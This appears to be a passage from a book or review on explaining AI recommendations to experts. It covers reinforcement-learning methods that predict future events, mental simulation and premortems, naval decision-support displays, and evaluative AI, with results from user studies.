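Most of the learning systems described so far reduce the future to a single number for each action, the expected total reward *Q*(*s*, *a*). This number doesn't show which events it stands for or when they should happen, and researchers have tried several ways to recover that information.

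*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that simulates a program's policy in a model of its environment. In the paper's example, the program crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. The program works with coordinates and numerical rewards, so separate classifiers translate each simulated situation into a concept such as "next to the monster". A template then turns the results into a sentence about the good and bad consequences of the next *n* actions. The user can also ask about a different route, and the method lists the consequences that only the program's route would have.

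This resembles an expectancy without a deadline, because the sentence groups the next *n* actions together. It also describes only the most likely course of events, so a doctor couldn't tell how often something else happens.

Running a policy forward shows what will probably happen, which may differ from what the program learned to expect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give an example from blackjack, where a player who goes over 21 loses. They trained one program on a small, fixed set of past games. It overestimated the risk that another card would take it over 21, so it stopped drawing too early. Simulating its play would not have revealed the overestimate.

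Their solution is to record the expected events during training. Each time the program updates a value, it also updates a table, *H*(*s*, *a*), of how often it should later find itself in each situation and take each action there. If *R*(*s*′, *a*′) is the reward for taking action *a*′ in situation *s*′, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ over *s*′ and *a*′ of *H*(*s*, *a*)[*s*′, *a*′] × *R*(*s*′, *a*′)

In other words, the expected events account exactly for the value that led the program to choose the action.

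Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct this table from the values after training. In their example, a program first chooses between an upper and a lower path. Each path leads to a second choice, where the better option earns 2 points and the other earns 1. The starting position is therefore worth 2 points, but that figure doesn't show which path the program will take. Similarly, a treatment's value could come from a quick recovery in blood pressure or from a slower one with less organ damage.

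The argument shows that the values alone are not enough when more than one policy is equally good. Developers can still run the finished policy and record what follows, which is often what a doctor most wants to know. The match between table and value is also exact only for programs small enough to store every situation in a table. Larger problems require neural networks, which make the match approximate.

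In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) made the predictions part of the decision. Their network first predicts human-specified features of the future, such as the damage each base will suffer, and then calculates an action's value from those predictions alone. They point out that van der Waa's simulated consequences, by contrast, may have played no part in the program's choice.

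They tested the design in a strategy game built on StarCraft II, in which two players send units along a top and a bottom lane to destroy each other's bases. The program won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained with. In one game against an unfamiliar opponent, the program had enough money to defend its bottom base from a large attack, but it bought only one building there and lost. It had never lost to an attack like this in training. Its predictions showed correctly that a bigger purchase would save the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. An experienced player who saw that comparison in time would have had good reason to overrule the program.

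### Adding the deadline

Yau's table and Lin's predictions both add up events over the whole future, so neither gives a time by which an event should happen. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the total into the reward expected at each of the next *N* steps. In their example, a drone can fly towards four coins worth 1 point each or a chest worth 4. The two routes have similar values, 3.52 and 3.26, but the step-by-step predictions show that the reward from the coins arrives one point at a time, while the reward from the chest arrives all at once at the end. They also retrained existing programs for Atari video games to make these predictions, with little loss of performance. A doctor can't observe a reward, though, so the predictions still can't be used as expectancies at the bedside.

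The closest method so far comes from Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. It estimates the probability that a named event will happen at a particular step:

*E*_h(*s*, *a*) = P(the event happens at step *h*, after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the policy)

An event such as the pressure reaching 65 for the first time can happen only once, so adding these probabilities up to a given step gives the chance that it happens by then. A designer could therefore fill in all three parts of an expectancy.

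Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi should pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it should refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and pick up the passenger no earlier than step 18. The estimates were very accurate on average. But for actions the policy chose, the largest errors in probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event, and for actions it rejected, one error reached 0.78. A doctor who relied on one of these rare bad estimates could lose trust in good advice or continue to trust bad advice.

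Medical records also restrict how precise the time limit can be. The vasopressin policy described earlier works in one-hour steps and Sivaraman's system in four-hour steps, so neither could predict what should happen within 30 minutes without more detailed data.

### Little testing with people, and none with experts

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment testing whether experts catch bad advice sooner when a recommendation comes with a dated, checkable expectancy. Lin and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Ruggeri and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the predictions. Van der Waa and colleagues showed sample explanations to 82 people, who preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, but the survey didn't test whether the explanations improved decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025)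 describes a randomised study of a related method with 70 people recruited online, who had to work out why a program had failed in a game.

Comparing the expected result with that of an alternative may not help either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found that people generally did better with a complete description of a policy than with a list of only its differences from a familiar policy, as long as the complete description was no longer than the list.

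The experiments that do use experts tend to stop before an expectancy can be tested. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 228 critical care physicians to choose treatments for written cases. Those who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time, although following the advice every time would have given only 32%. They often improved weak advice by choosing a plan close to the recommended one. But the physicians made one decision per case and never saw how a patient responded, so they could not check an expectancy against what happened next. Testing one would take a simulated ward or a wargame that continues after the decision.

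### Misses that mislead, and plans with no early sign

Sometimes an expected event fails to happen for reasons unrelated to the assessment. At another fire Klein and colleagues studied, the officer in charge worried when several minutes passed without white smoke. Then his crew radioed that steel safety doors were blocking their way to the third floor. The crew hadn't reached the fire yet, so the missing smoke didn't show whether water would work.

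The equivalent in intensive care is a drug pump that isn't running. Suppose this happens to one patient in ten, whether or not the assessment is right, and keeps the pressure below 65. A miss then lowers the chance that the assessment is right only to about 0.47, rather than 0.40. If the doctor checks the pump and finds it working, the chance drops to 0.40.

This also suggests how to deal with experts who explain away a miss they should take seriously. A doctor committed to a diagnosis can usually blame a faulty pump or a badly placed sensor, but that excuse is reasonable only if someone checks. An explanation could list the one or two checks to make first. Fixing the threshold and the deadline in advance should also make it harder to decide afterwards that 61 was close enough, though nobody seems to have tested this with experts. Experts may also need to act on a miss before they can explain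 it, as the captain rightly did when he left the burning house.

A patient can miss the target even when the assessment is right. A doctor who dropped the advice after every miss would catch 21 of the 30 wrong assessments in the table, but would also abandon 14 of the 70 right ones. The doctor would do better to treat a miss as a reason to examine the patient again, or to wait for a second sign if there is time. Suppose the need for oxygen keeps rising in 30% of patients whose assessment is right and 65% of those whose assessment is wrong, regardless of their blood pressure. If that happens after the blood pressure has already missed its target, the chance that the assessment is right falls from 0.40 to about 0.24.

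Some good strategies give no early sign of success. A chess sacrifice can look like a blunder for ten moves, and a plan to deceive an enemy may be working best when nothing seems to be happening. An enemy who knows what sign a commander is waiting for may also stage it. When a plan is slow, it can help to check for intermediate events. Someone watching the taxi with 9 units of fuel would see no passenger for 18 steps, but could check much sooner whether it had stopped to refuel. If no such event is due before it is too late to change course, the explanation should make that clear, because the expert then has to judge the plan before it starts.

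## Mental simulation: showing how a course of action would play out

People can judge a plan before it starts by imagining carrying it out. A consultant who reads "norepinephrine, no more fluid" might picture the blood vessels narrowing and the blood pressure rising, then realize that the patient's weak heart will have to pump against more resistance. The pressure could therefore improve without any more blood reaching the organs. The consultant might accept the plan anyway, change it by having a drug ready to strengthen the heartbeat, or reject it. An explanation could show such a sequence on a screen, including steps the consultant hasn't thought of.

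### Three moving parts and six steps

Klein and Crandall examined 102 descriptions of mental simulations. *Visualization of the Battlefield* (Ainslie, 1996), a report for the US Army to which Klein's company contributed, summarises the results. The median simulation involved about six changes of state and varied three causal factors. Klein turns these medians into limits in a passage quoted by the e-book service Bookmate, with "a maximum of three moving parts" and six steps. But some of the simulations varied as many as six factors.

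In *Sources of Power*, Klein attributes the limits on mental simulation to working memory. People can work around them by drawing a diagram or by treating several steps as one. "Put the patient on a ventilator" is one step to a consultant but a dozen to a student, so a six-step display can cover much more of the future for consultants than for students.

In Klein and Crandall's model, a person first decides what the simulation is for and fixes its starting point, its end point or both. They then pick the causal factors, assemble the sequence and check that it makes sense, covers what matters and is relevant to the goal. To test a plan, they go through the steps one by one, looking for pitfalls and for places where the next step doesn't follow. They may run a small simulation of a doubtful step. They often end up with an overall feeling about whether the plan would work.

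Difficulty building a simulation is also informative. The cruiser commander in the Persian Gulf couldn't imagine an attacking pilot flying as the Iranians did, and he took that as evidence that they weren't attacking.

According to Ainslie, experts typically use mental simulation to test a course of action only when it is unfamiliar. Christensen and Schunn (2009), in *The Role and Impact of Mental Simulation in Design*, similarly found that engineering designers tended to start simulations from ideas they were unusually unsure about. Showing how a recommended action would play out is therefore likely to be most useful when the advice is surprising. It might also help under stress, which makes mental simulation harder.

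### Searches and rollouts

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so there are about 1.8 billion (35⁶) possible sequences of six moves, three for each side. A chess engine can skip most of them because it can prove that they wouldn't change its choice, but it still examines millions of positions. An expert who simulates a plan follows one or a few sequences, using experience to choose them.

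A rollout is one sampled future. The program starts from the present situation, takes the action its policy recommends, draws a possible result at random and repeats. A single rollout can look like a forecast but leave out something important. If a disaster occurs in 20% of possible futures, one rollout will miss it 80% of the time. Ten independent rollouts will all miss it about 11% of the time.

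More rollouts don't help if the simulator is wrong. If it leaves out this patient's heart failure, a thousand rollouts will all show the heart coping.

### Main lines and patient trajectories

A chess engine's main line is the sequence it expects if both players choose the best moves it has found. The engine scores the positions at the end of its search and works backwards. In the simplest version, with *V* as the score from the engine's own side, the value of a move *a* is

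value(*a*) = min over replies *b* of *V*(position after *a* and *b*)

and the engine plays the move with the highest value. In other words, it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that hurts it most.

The main line shows only one reply to each move. This hardly matters in a forced sequence, where each check leaves the king only one legal move. In a quiet position, the opponent may have ten reasonable replies, and the main line doesn't show what happens after the second-best one. Players can at least check that reply with the engine. A commander has a harder problem, because the enemy's best reply depends on what the enemy wants, and the program may be wrong about that. Ainslie quotes a retired US general, Pete Taylor, who thought it essential for commanders to go out and look back at their own defensive position from the enemy's viewpoint.

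A projected patient trajectory is a curve of a measure such as blood pressure or oxygen need over the coming hours under a proposed treatment. A program calculates it from past records of similar patients. The curve often shows an average, which may not match any actual patient's course. Suppose a patient needs 50% oxygen now. In half of similar patients, the need falls to 40% within six hours, and in the other half it rises to 70%. The average is 55%, which looks like a slight worsening, although every patient either improved or got much worse.

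### A side-by-side view of another action

Someone who doubts a recommendation often has an alternative in mind. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a display that shows what another action would have led to. In the study, programs drove a simulated car on a motorway. At a chosen moment, COViz makes the program take its second-best action once and then lets it drive as usual for seven steps. A video shows the actual car and a red rectangle marking where it would have been.

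To choose which moments to show, the researchers compared the program's own estimates of how good the two final situations were:

importance = | *V*(end of actual path) − *V*(end of alternative path) |

The method changes only one action and then lets the program resume its own choices, so a car that has changed lanes can change back. When the researchers tried another way of choosing moments, the two paths were almost identical. Changing only one action would be a serious limitation in medicine, because a doctor who asks "what if I gave more fluid?" usually means a plan for the next few hours, not a single dose followed by the program's own treatment.

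The researchers trained three programs that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. People recruited online watched four clips of each program and then judged which of two rewards mattered more in its decisions. Some saw COViz, some saw bars showing how much of each reward the program was predicted to earn, and some saw both.

| Explanation added to the clips | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
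|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

People who saw both explanations did significantly better than people who saw either one alone. Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for single explanations as better than random, which is puzzling because a guess between two rewards should be right half the time. On these numbers, viewers can't work out why the program prefers its own action just by seeing where another action leads. They also need to know what the program counts as a good result.

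All 49 people in the second study used all three kinds of explanation. COViz was ranked first by 28 of them, and 26 ranked the combination last, although it gave the best results. They always used the combination after the other two, so practice may have improved those results, but the first study didn't have this problem and found the same advantage.

### A causal chain from one action to the next

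A display can also describe the route from an action to its goal in words. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this for a program that plays StarCraft II. The researchers drew a graph by hand of what affects what in the game. For example, having barracks makes it possible to train soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. Their method then used records from the program's training to estimate the size of each effect. If a viewer asks why the program didn't build barracks, the method uses a template to answer, for example, that supply depots are more desirable now, given the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

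The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. They all watched five clips, and three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions, while the fourth received no explanations. All participants then predicted the program's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

The group given causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, and the group given no explanations averaged 8.5. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. A third group, which was told only which variables an action was likely to increase, averaged 9.0. The last group saw more detailed causal explanations and averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than no explanation. The extra detail didn't help, as one might expect if people can follow only a few factors at once.

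The group's next study began by examining how people themselves explain such a program. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations, which often mentioned a later action that the present one would make possible. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes, and somebody slips on the ice the next day.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method for explaining an action partly by the later action it enables. A decision tree learns to imitate the program and supplies the reasons for its present action. A neural network, trained on sequences of the program's past moves, predicts the later action. A typical explanation is that the program is training soldiers now because it has too few, and that this will enable it to attack. The explanation leaves out when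 the attack would happen, how likely it is to succeed and how the enemy would respond. It also can't include anything missing from the hand-drawn graph, and the researchers acknowledge that drawing one may be infeasible for larger problems.

They tested the method on 90 people, each of whom saw three scenarios with a different kind of explanation for each.

| Correct answers | No explanation | Causal explanation | With later action |
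|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the program | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations that included the later action were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they beat the plain causal explanation only in the building task. In that task, participants chose their own next action instead of predicting the program's. This makes it the closest of the three to using advice, so the large improvement is encouraging. But the task was to put up a series of structures, so participants who knew the next step already knew most of what to do.

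### Planners and clinicians

These participants were members of the public watching games. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), regard prediction tasks as a promising way to study how people understand an AI system, but also stress the need to test how well the person and the system perform together. A commander who correctly predicts that a program will attack may still be wrong to allow the attack.

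Such displays would suit military staffs, who already simulate their plans. A US Army text quoted by Ainslie defines wargaming as "a conscious attempt to visualize the flow of a battle". Planners work through each course of action against the enemy's likely responses and compare the results. Park and colleagues describe AI platforms for this stage of planning, and experiments in which language models played opposing national leaders in simulated crises. They add that public evaluations of complete systems for automating courses of action remain limited. A program that simulates a battle must still convey the result to someone who can follow about three factors, and there is little public evidence on how well any of these systems does that.

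Medicine has a similar gap. In the simulated ward described earlier, intensive-care physicians saw a predicted effect on mortality next to the AI's doses. This forecast of the outcome doesn't let a physician look for the step where the treatment might go wrong.

### Confidence without accuracy

A vivid simulation of a plan may make people more confident in it without making them better at judging it. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that they then became more confident that it was true.

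*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study by Ross and colleagues (1977), who asked people to read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain why a certain event, such as a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in the patient's life. Although the readers knew the event was hypothetical, they came to think it more likely. In another study, people who had been asked to explain a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

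Koehler argues that to explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true. They then look for evidence that fits it, interpret unclear evidence in its favour, and neglect the alternatives. To follow an animation of a patient's recovery, a doctor similarly has to assume for the moment that the patient will recover.

Klein reports that people put effort into building a mental simulation and "tend to fall in love with it". When contrary evidence arrives, they explain it away piece by piece and lose track of how much they have dismissed. Klein thinks they will keep patching the original simulation until they have an alternative.

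People in the studies Koehler reviewed did the explaining or imagining themselves, so the effect could be weaker for someone who only watches. It could also be stronger, because struggling to imagine how a plan would work is a useful warning, which a smooth animation removes.

Two experiments on AI displays don't settle whether a persuasive sequence makes a bad plan harder to reject, because neither asked people to judge whether a proposed plan was good. Amitai and colleagues' first group of participants were right 42% of the time with COViz and 64% with COViz and reward bars together, but their confidence ratings were almost identical, at 4.04 and 4.03 out of 5. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy. But the ratings did not differ significantly between any of the explanations, so the study doesn't show that watching alternative futures raised confidence. In Madumal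 and colleagues' 2019 experiment, causal explanations improved predictions without significantly increasing trust, which is the reverse of what the objection predicts.

### The arithmetic of a five-step plan

Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which succeeds nine times in ten. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Success is the most likely result at each step, so a display that always follows the most likely branch will show the whole plan working, even though something goes wrong 41% of the time. A viewer who finds each step convincing may not notice how the small risks add up.

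The same multiplication works if 90% is each step's chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. If the 90% figures are separate averages, the overall chance depends on how the failures are related. It could be as high as 90% if all five steps fail on the same occasions, perhaps because of bad weather, and as low as 50% if no two ever fail together. The calculation also gives only the chance that every step goes as shown. The chance of success can be higher, because good commanders repair plans as they go.

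Marking the weakest step in a plan shows an expert where a repair would help most. A plan with five steps that each succeed 90% of the time works about 59% of the time. So does a plan with four steps that each succeed 97% of the time and a fifth that succeeds 67% of the time. Raising the weak step to 90% brings the second plan to about 80%, while raising any one step of the first plan to 97% brings it only to about 64%. An expert who sees only "59%" can't tell which plan it is, or whether to repair one step or look for a different plan.

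### Several futures, and futures in which the plan failed

Another remedy is to show more than one possible outcome. Hirt and Markman ran three experiments in which people explained either one outcome or two before judging how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, seemingly because it led people to think of further possibilities on their own. The effect also depended on how plausible people found the second outcome, so adding a far-fetched disaster to a display for balance may do little. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, also found that the number of causal scenarios people generate affects how probable the main one seems.

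A display for the invented patient might show two futures. The pressure recovers in both, but in one the need for oxygen falls, while in the other the heart struggles and the organs still get too little blood. Each future needs a percentage beside it, because an expert who sees two equal panels could otherwise assume they are equally likely. Two or three well-chosen futures would probably suit an expert better than a hundred overlapping curves, given how few factors people can handle at once, though the experiments described here didn't compare the two.

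In a premortem, Klein's team asks planners to imagine that it is some months from now and their plan has failed, so that they look for what went wrong. Klein had expected people, especially less experienced ones, to be too confident once they had a plan. Klein reports that the team tested the method and that it "seems to reduce confidence in the original plan".

A drop in planners' confidence is weak evidence that premortems improve decisions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the planners were overconfident, and a premortem could also put them off a good plan. Koehler's account predicts the drop, because explaining a failure means treating it as true for a while, which should make failure seem more likely whether or not the plan is sound. A better test would give experts both good and bad plans and measure whether a premortem helps them tell the two apart.

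An AI system could search its simulated futures for those in which its recommendation failed and present them to the user. Staff at a headquarters with a day to plan could discuss several, but a doctor treating a patient whose blood pressure is 58 mmHg has time for perhaps one sentence, such as "If this fails, the most likely reason is that the heart can't pump against the higher pressure."

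## Evidence for and against, and comparison with rival options

A warning that the heart may not cope with a higher pressure is evidence against the recommendation. Such evidence matters most when a case fits no familiar pattern, or fits two patterns that call for opposite actions.

### When recognition runs out

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) shows how the same evidence can fit several explanations. In its example, an aircraft approaches a warship near a coast and doesn't answer the radio. The pilot could be attacking, trying to harass the crew, or flying without equipment that receives the warning. Crews generally see little threat in an aircraft above 20,000 feet and more in one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft may slow down at low altitude to improve its aim or for an innocent reason. About twelve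 variables help a crew judge what an aircraft is and what it intends, and two or three of them often don't settle the question.

When facts are missing or seem to contradict each other, experts switch from matching to building a story. Hutchins and colleagues follow an account by the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, in which people form a set of possible actions while they build the story, and decide when the story fits one of them. The story must also account for awkward facts, so people often add an assumption. For example, an officer who believes that a high-flying aircraft is hostile may have to assume that it will dive later.

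Two fatal misjudgements led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In 1987, the commander of the USS *Stark* judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and its missiles killed members of his crew. In 1988, the commander of the USS *Vincennes* judged an approaching aircraft hostile and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. TADMUS built displays around the way experienced officers decide.

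### Four lists for one assessment

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe a display they designed for story building. It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft or ship, the missing data, and the assumptions an officer would have to "buy into" to accept that assessment.

The sepsis advice rests on the assessment that the patient's heart is not coping with the fluid. A display of the same kind might contain:

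| | The heart is not coping with the fluid |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | History of heart failure; the last half-litre barely raised the pressure; the need for oxygen rose afterwards |
| Evidence against | A chest X-ray six hours ago showed no fluid in the lungs |
| Unknown | How well the heart is pumping now; whether the neck veins are swollen |
| Assumption | The fluid has built up since the X-ray |

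The assumption reconciles the X-ray with the rest of the evidence. It also suggests a next step, since a new X-ray or an ultrasound scan would test it within minutes. The naval display worked the same way. An officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried a weapon in order to treat it as a threat, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

A single confidence score would not show whether evidence is missing or conflicting. If a doctor is unsure because nobody has scanned the heart, they should order a scan, but if the X-ray contradicts the blood pressure, they may need a different explanation of the patient's condition.

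The designers also hoped to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what a person already believes. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced naval personnel showed this bias in their normal duties, and a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of the bias when their displays made clear what was uncertain about the enemy's positions.

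### Eight naval teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the displays with eight expert teams in a simulated combat centre. The experiment focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who make the air-defence decisions. Each team ran four scenarios, two with its usual equipment alone and two with the new system added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which the teams had to deal quickly with a great many aircraft and ships, some of them highly ambiguous.

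Only one of the displays was for story building. Another plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and of the ship's. A chart showed which planned responses were due, and when. Other displays summarised the data on one contact, ranked the contacts by priority, listed alerts, and compared a contact with known threats.

At set times, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new system identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario (*p* < 0.05), but the difference had disappeared by the end, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious to everyone. Teams with the system were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat (*p* < 0.05).

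They did not differ in how many contacts they warned or illuminated with radar. Several experts argued that these acts are provocative and that a well-informed commander might rightly avoid them. The experts may be right, but then it is hard to know what result would have counted against the system.

Team members exchanged less basic information by voice when they had the displays. Observers who checked once a minute found the two officers looking at the system 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They mostly used the displays designed for quick decisions, but thought the lists of evidence helped substantially when the data conflicted and there was time to read the lists. They also rated the lists highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, though this rating is their opinion rather than a count of attacks avoided.

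This is unusually good evidence, because real experts had to act as a situation unfolded. But the researchers lacked the resources to measure what each display contributed. The improvement could have come entirely from better labels and a record of past movements, which reduce how much an officer has to remember. In earlier tests, crews had mixed up contact numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and had recalled climbing aircraft as descending. A display that prevents such errors would help even if it didn't suit the way experts reason. The experiment also compared the system only with the old equipment, not with a rival design, and the teams used a somewhat different version from the one the paper describes.

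Designers can start from a sound theory of how experts think and still build something that experts don't want. The display that compared a contact with known threats used coloured squares to show whether each of eight measurements fitted the pattern of a threat. The officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. It should have suited the officers best, because matching features was by far the most common strategy in the interviews with AEGIS crews. The picture of an aircraft's path also supported matching, and the officers rated it highly. Perhaps they recognised a movement as a whole and had little use for a checklist of its parts.

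### Miller's case against recommendations

The naval system assessed whether each contact was a threat and reminded officers of responses already laid down in their orders, rather than choosing an action from scratch. Hutchins and colleagues contrast status displays, which show what is known about a situation, with command displays, which give an instruction without a reason. They cite research in which people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays, apparently because they didn't have to infer the situation from an instruction.

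The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, arguing that a decision aid need not recommend anything. He asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. Miller thinks most explainable AI is like Bluster and should be more like Prudence. He calls this approach evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

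One of Miller's arguments is that evaluative AI gives people more control. A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, reject it or ask for reasons, but the reasons only concern what the machine recommended. A doctor who favours giving another half-litre of fluid instead gets no help judging whether that would work. With evaluative AI, the doctor chooses which options to examine, and when.

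The other argument is that presenting evidence fits the way people decide. Miller relies on Klein and colleagues' account of how people make sense of events, in which experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence about each in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against an idea as well as for it. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, the trainee anaesthetists who handled a crisis best quickly settled on an idea and then tried to prove it wrong. Those who fixated on an initial idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

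Rudolph's result supports giving doctors evidence against their own first idea. It gives less support to presenting every option equally prominently, which might encourage the kind of open-mindedness that did little to help the trainees.

Miller's main example is the diagnosis of a skin lesion. A program analyses a picture of the lesion, narrows seven possible conditions to three, and lists the evidence for and against whichever one the doctor selects. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind. A course of action is harder to assess this way because much of the evidence consists of forecasts, such as the benefit of another half-litre, rather than things the doctor can already see, such as the colour of a lesion.

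Evidence about a person's own ideas also can't reveal an idea they never had. The fire officer on the overpass needed someone to mention rope, and a grandmaster may need a chess engine to point out the winning move. Miller partly allows for this by letting the system offer a shortlist of likely options. But if a program is much better than the expert at choosing among them, hiding its choice deprives the expert of useful information.

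### How to weigh a piece of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a program. They used a measure called the weight of evidence, which shows how strongly a finding *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight = log [ P(*x*, if *h* is true) / P(*x*, if *h* is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the invented patient's rising need for oxygen has only two possible causes, fluid in the lungs and worsening pneumonia, which are equally likely at first. The need for oxygen jumps after a half-litre of fluid, as it does in 60% of patients with fluid in the lungs and 20% of those with worsening pneumonia. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives a weight of about 1.10. An ultrasound scan then shows a pattern found in 25% of patients with fluid in the lungs and 50% of those with worsening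 pneumonia, for a weight of about −0.69. The total is 0.41, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the problem is fluid in the lungs.

A doctor can see from these weights that the two findings point in opposite directions and that the case is still close. Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent once the explanation for them is known, which Le and colleagues' program assumed. If two findings are signs of the same thing, such as crackling sounds in the lungs and cloudy patches on an X-ray, the sum counts it twice.

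### Tests with the public

Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and others saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges without the answer. Participants gave each range a probability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between such probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better.

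| | AI's answer and evidence | Evidence for AI's answer, answer hidden | Evidence on all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence on all three ranges scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. They made fewer errors from following the AI, but also missed its help slightly more often than people who saw its answer. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. In a follow-up study in which people explained their choices, everyone chose medium, but the true answer was high. Hiding the AI's answer doesn't protect people from its mistakes if the evidence contains the same mistake.

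The researchers also chose houses on which the AI was wrong half the time, which favours any display that makes people rely on it less. Showing evidence on all three ranges would produce more correct answers only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time, assuming that the percentages in the table stayed the same with a better AI and that everyone who rejected a wrong answer picked the right one.

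*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In its experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 facts, such as age, education and smoking status, to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income.

| Help given | Brier score | Average time per estimate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
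| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Scores did not differ significantly, but people who saw evidence took significantly longer than those who saw only an estimate. Among those who had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened it every time. Kornowicz produced the evidence by sorting SHAP values into positive and negative ones, so it was a feature attribution in two columns and had all the weaknesses of feature attribution. It also didn't connect the facts into a story about the person. The experiment suggests that labelling evidence "for" and "against" doesn't by itself make an explanation useful.

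### A lower threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how recommendations change people's mistakes. Their 290 participants, all members of the public, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people had no help, some received evidence to explore without a recommendation, and three groups received a recommendation, either alone or with further information.

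Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People given only evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller then separated how well people told real themes from false ones, *d*′, from how much evidence they needed before saying yes, *c*. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone spots and *F* the share of false ones that they accept, then

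*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Imagine that Ann spots 50% of real themes and accepts 10% of false ones, while Ben spots 60% and accepts 15%. They are almost equally good at the task, with *d*′ at 1.28 and 1.29. But Ben says yes more readily, and his threshold is 0.39 to Ann's 0.64.

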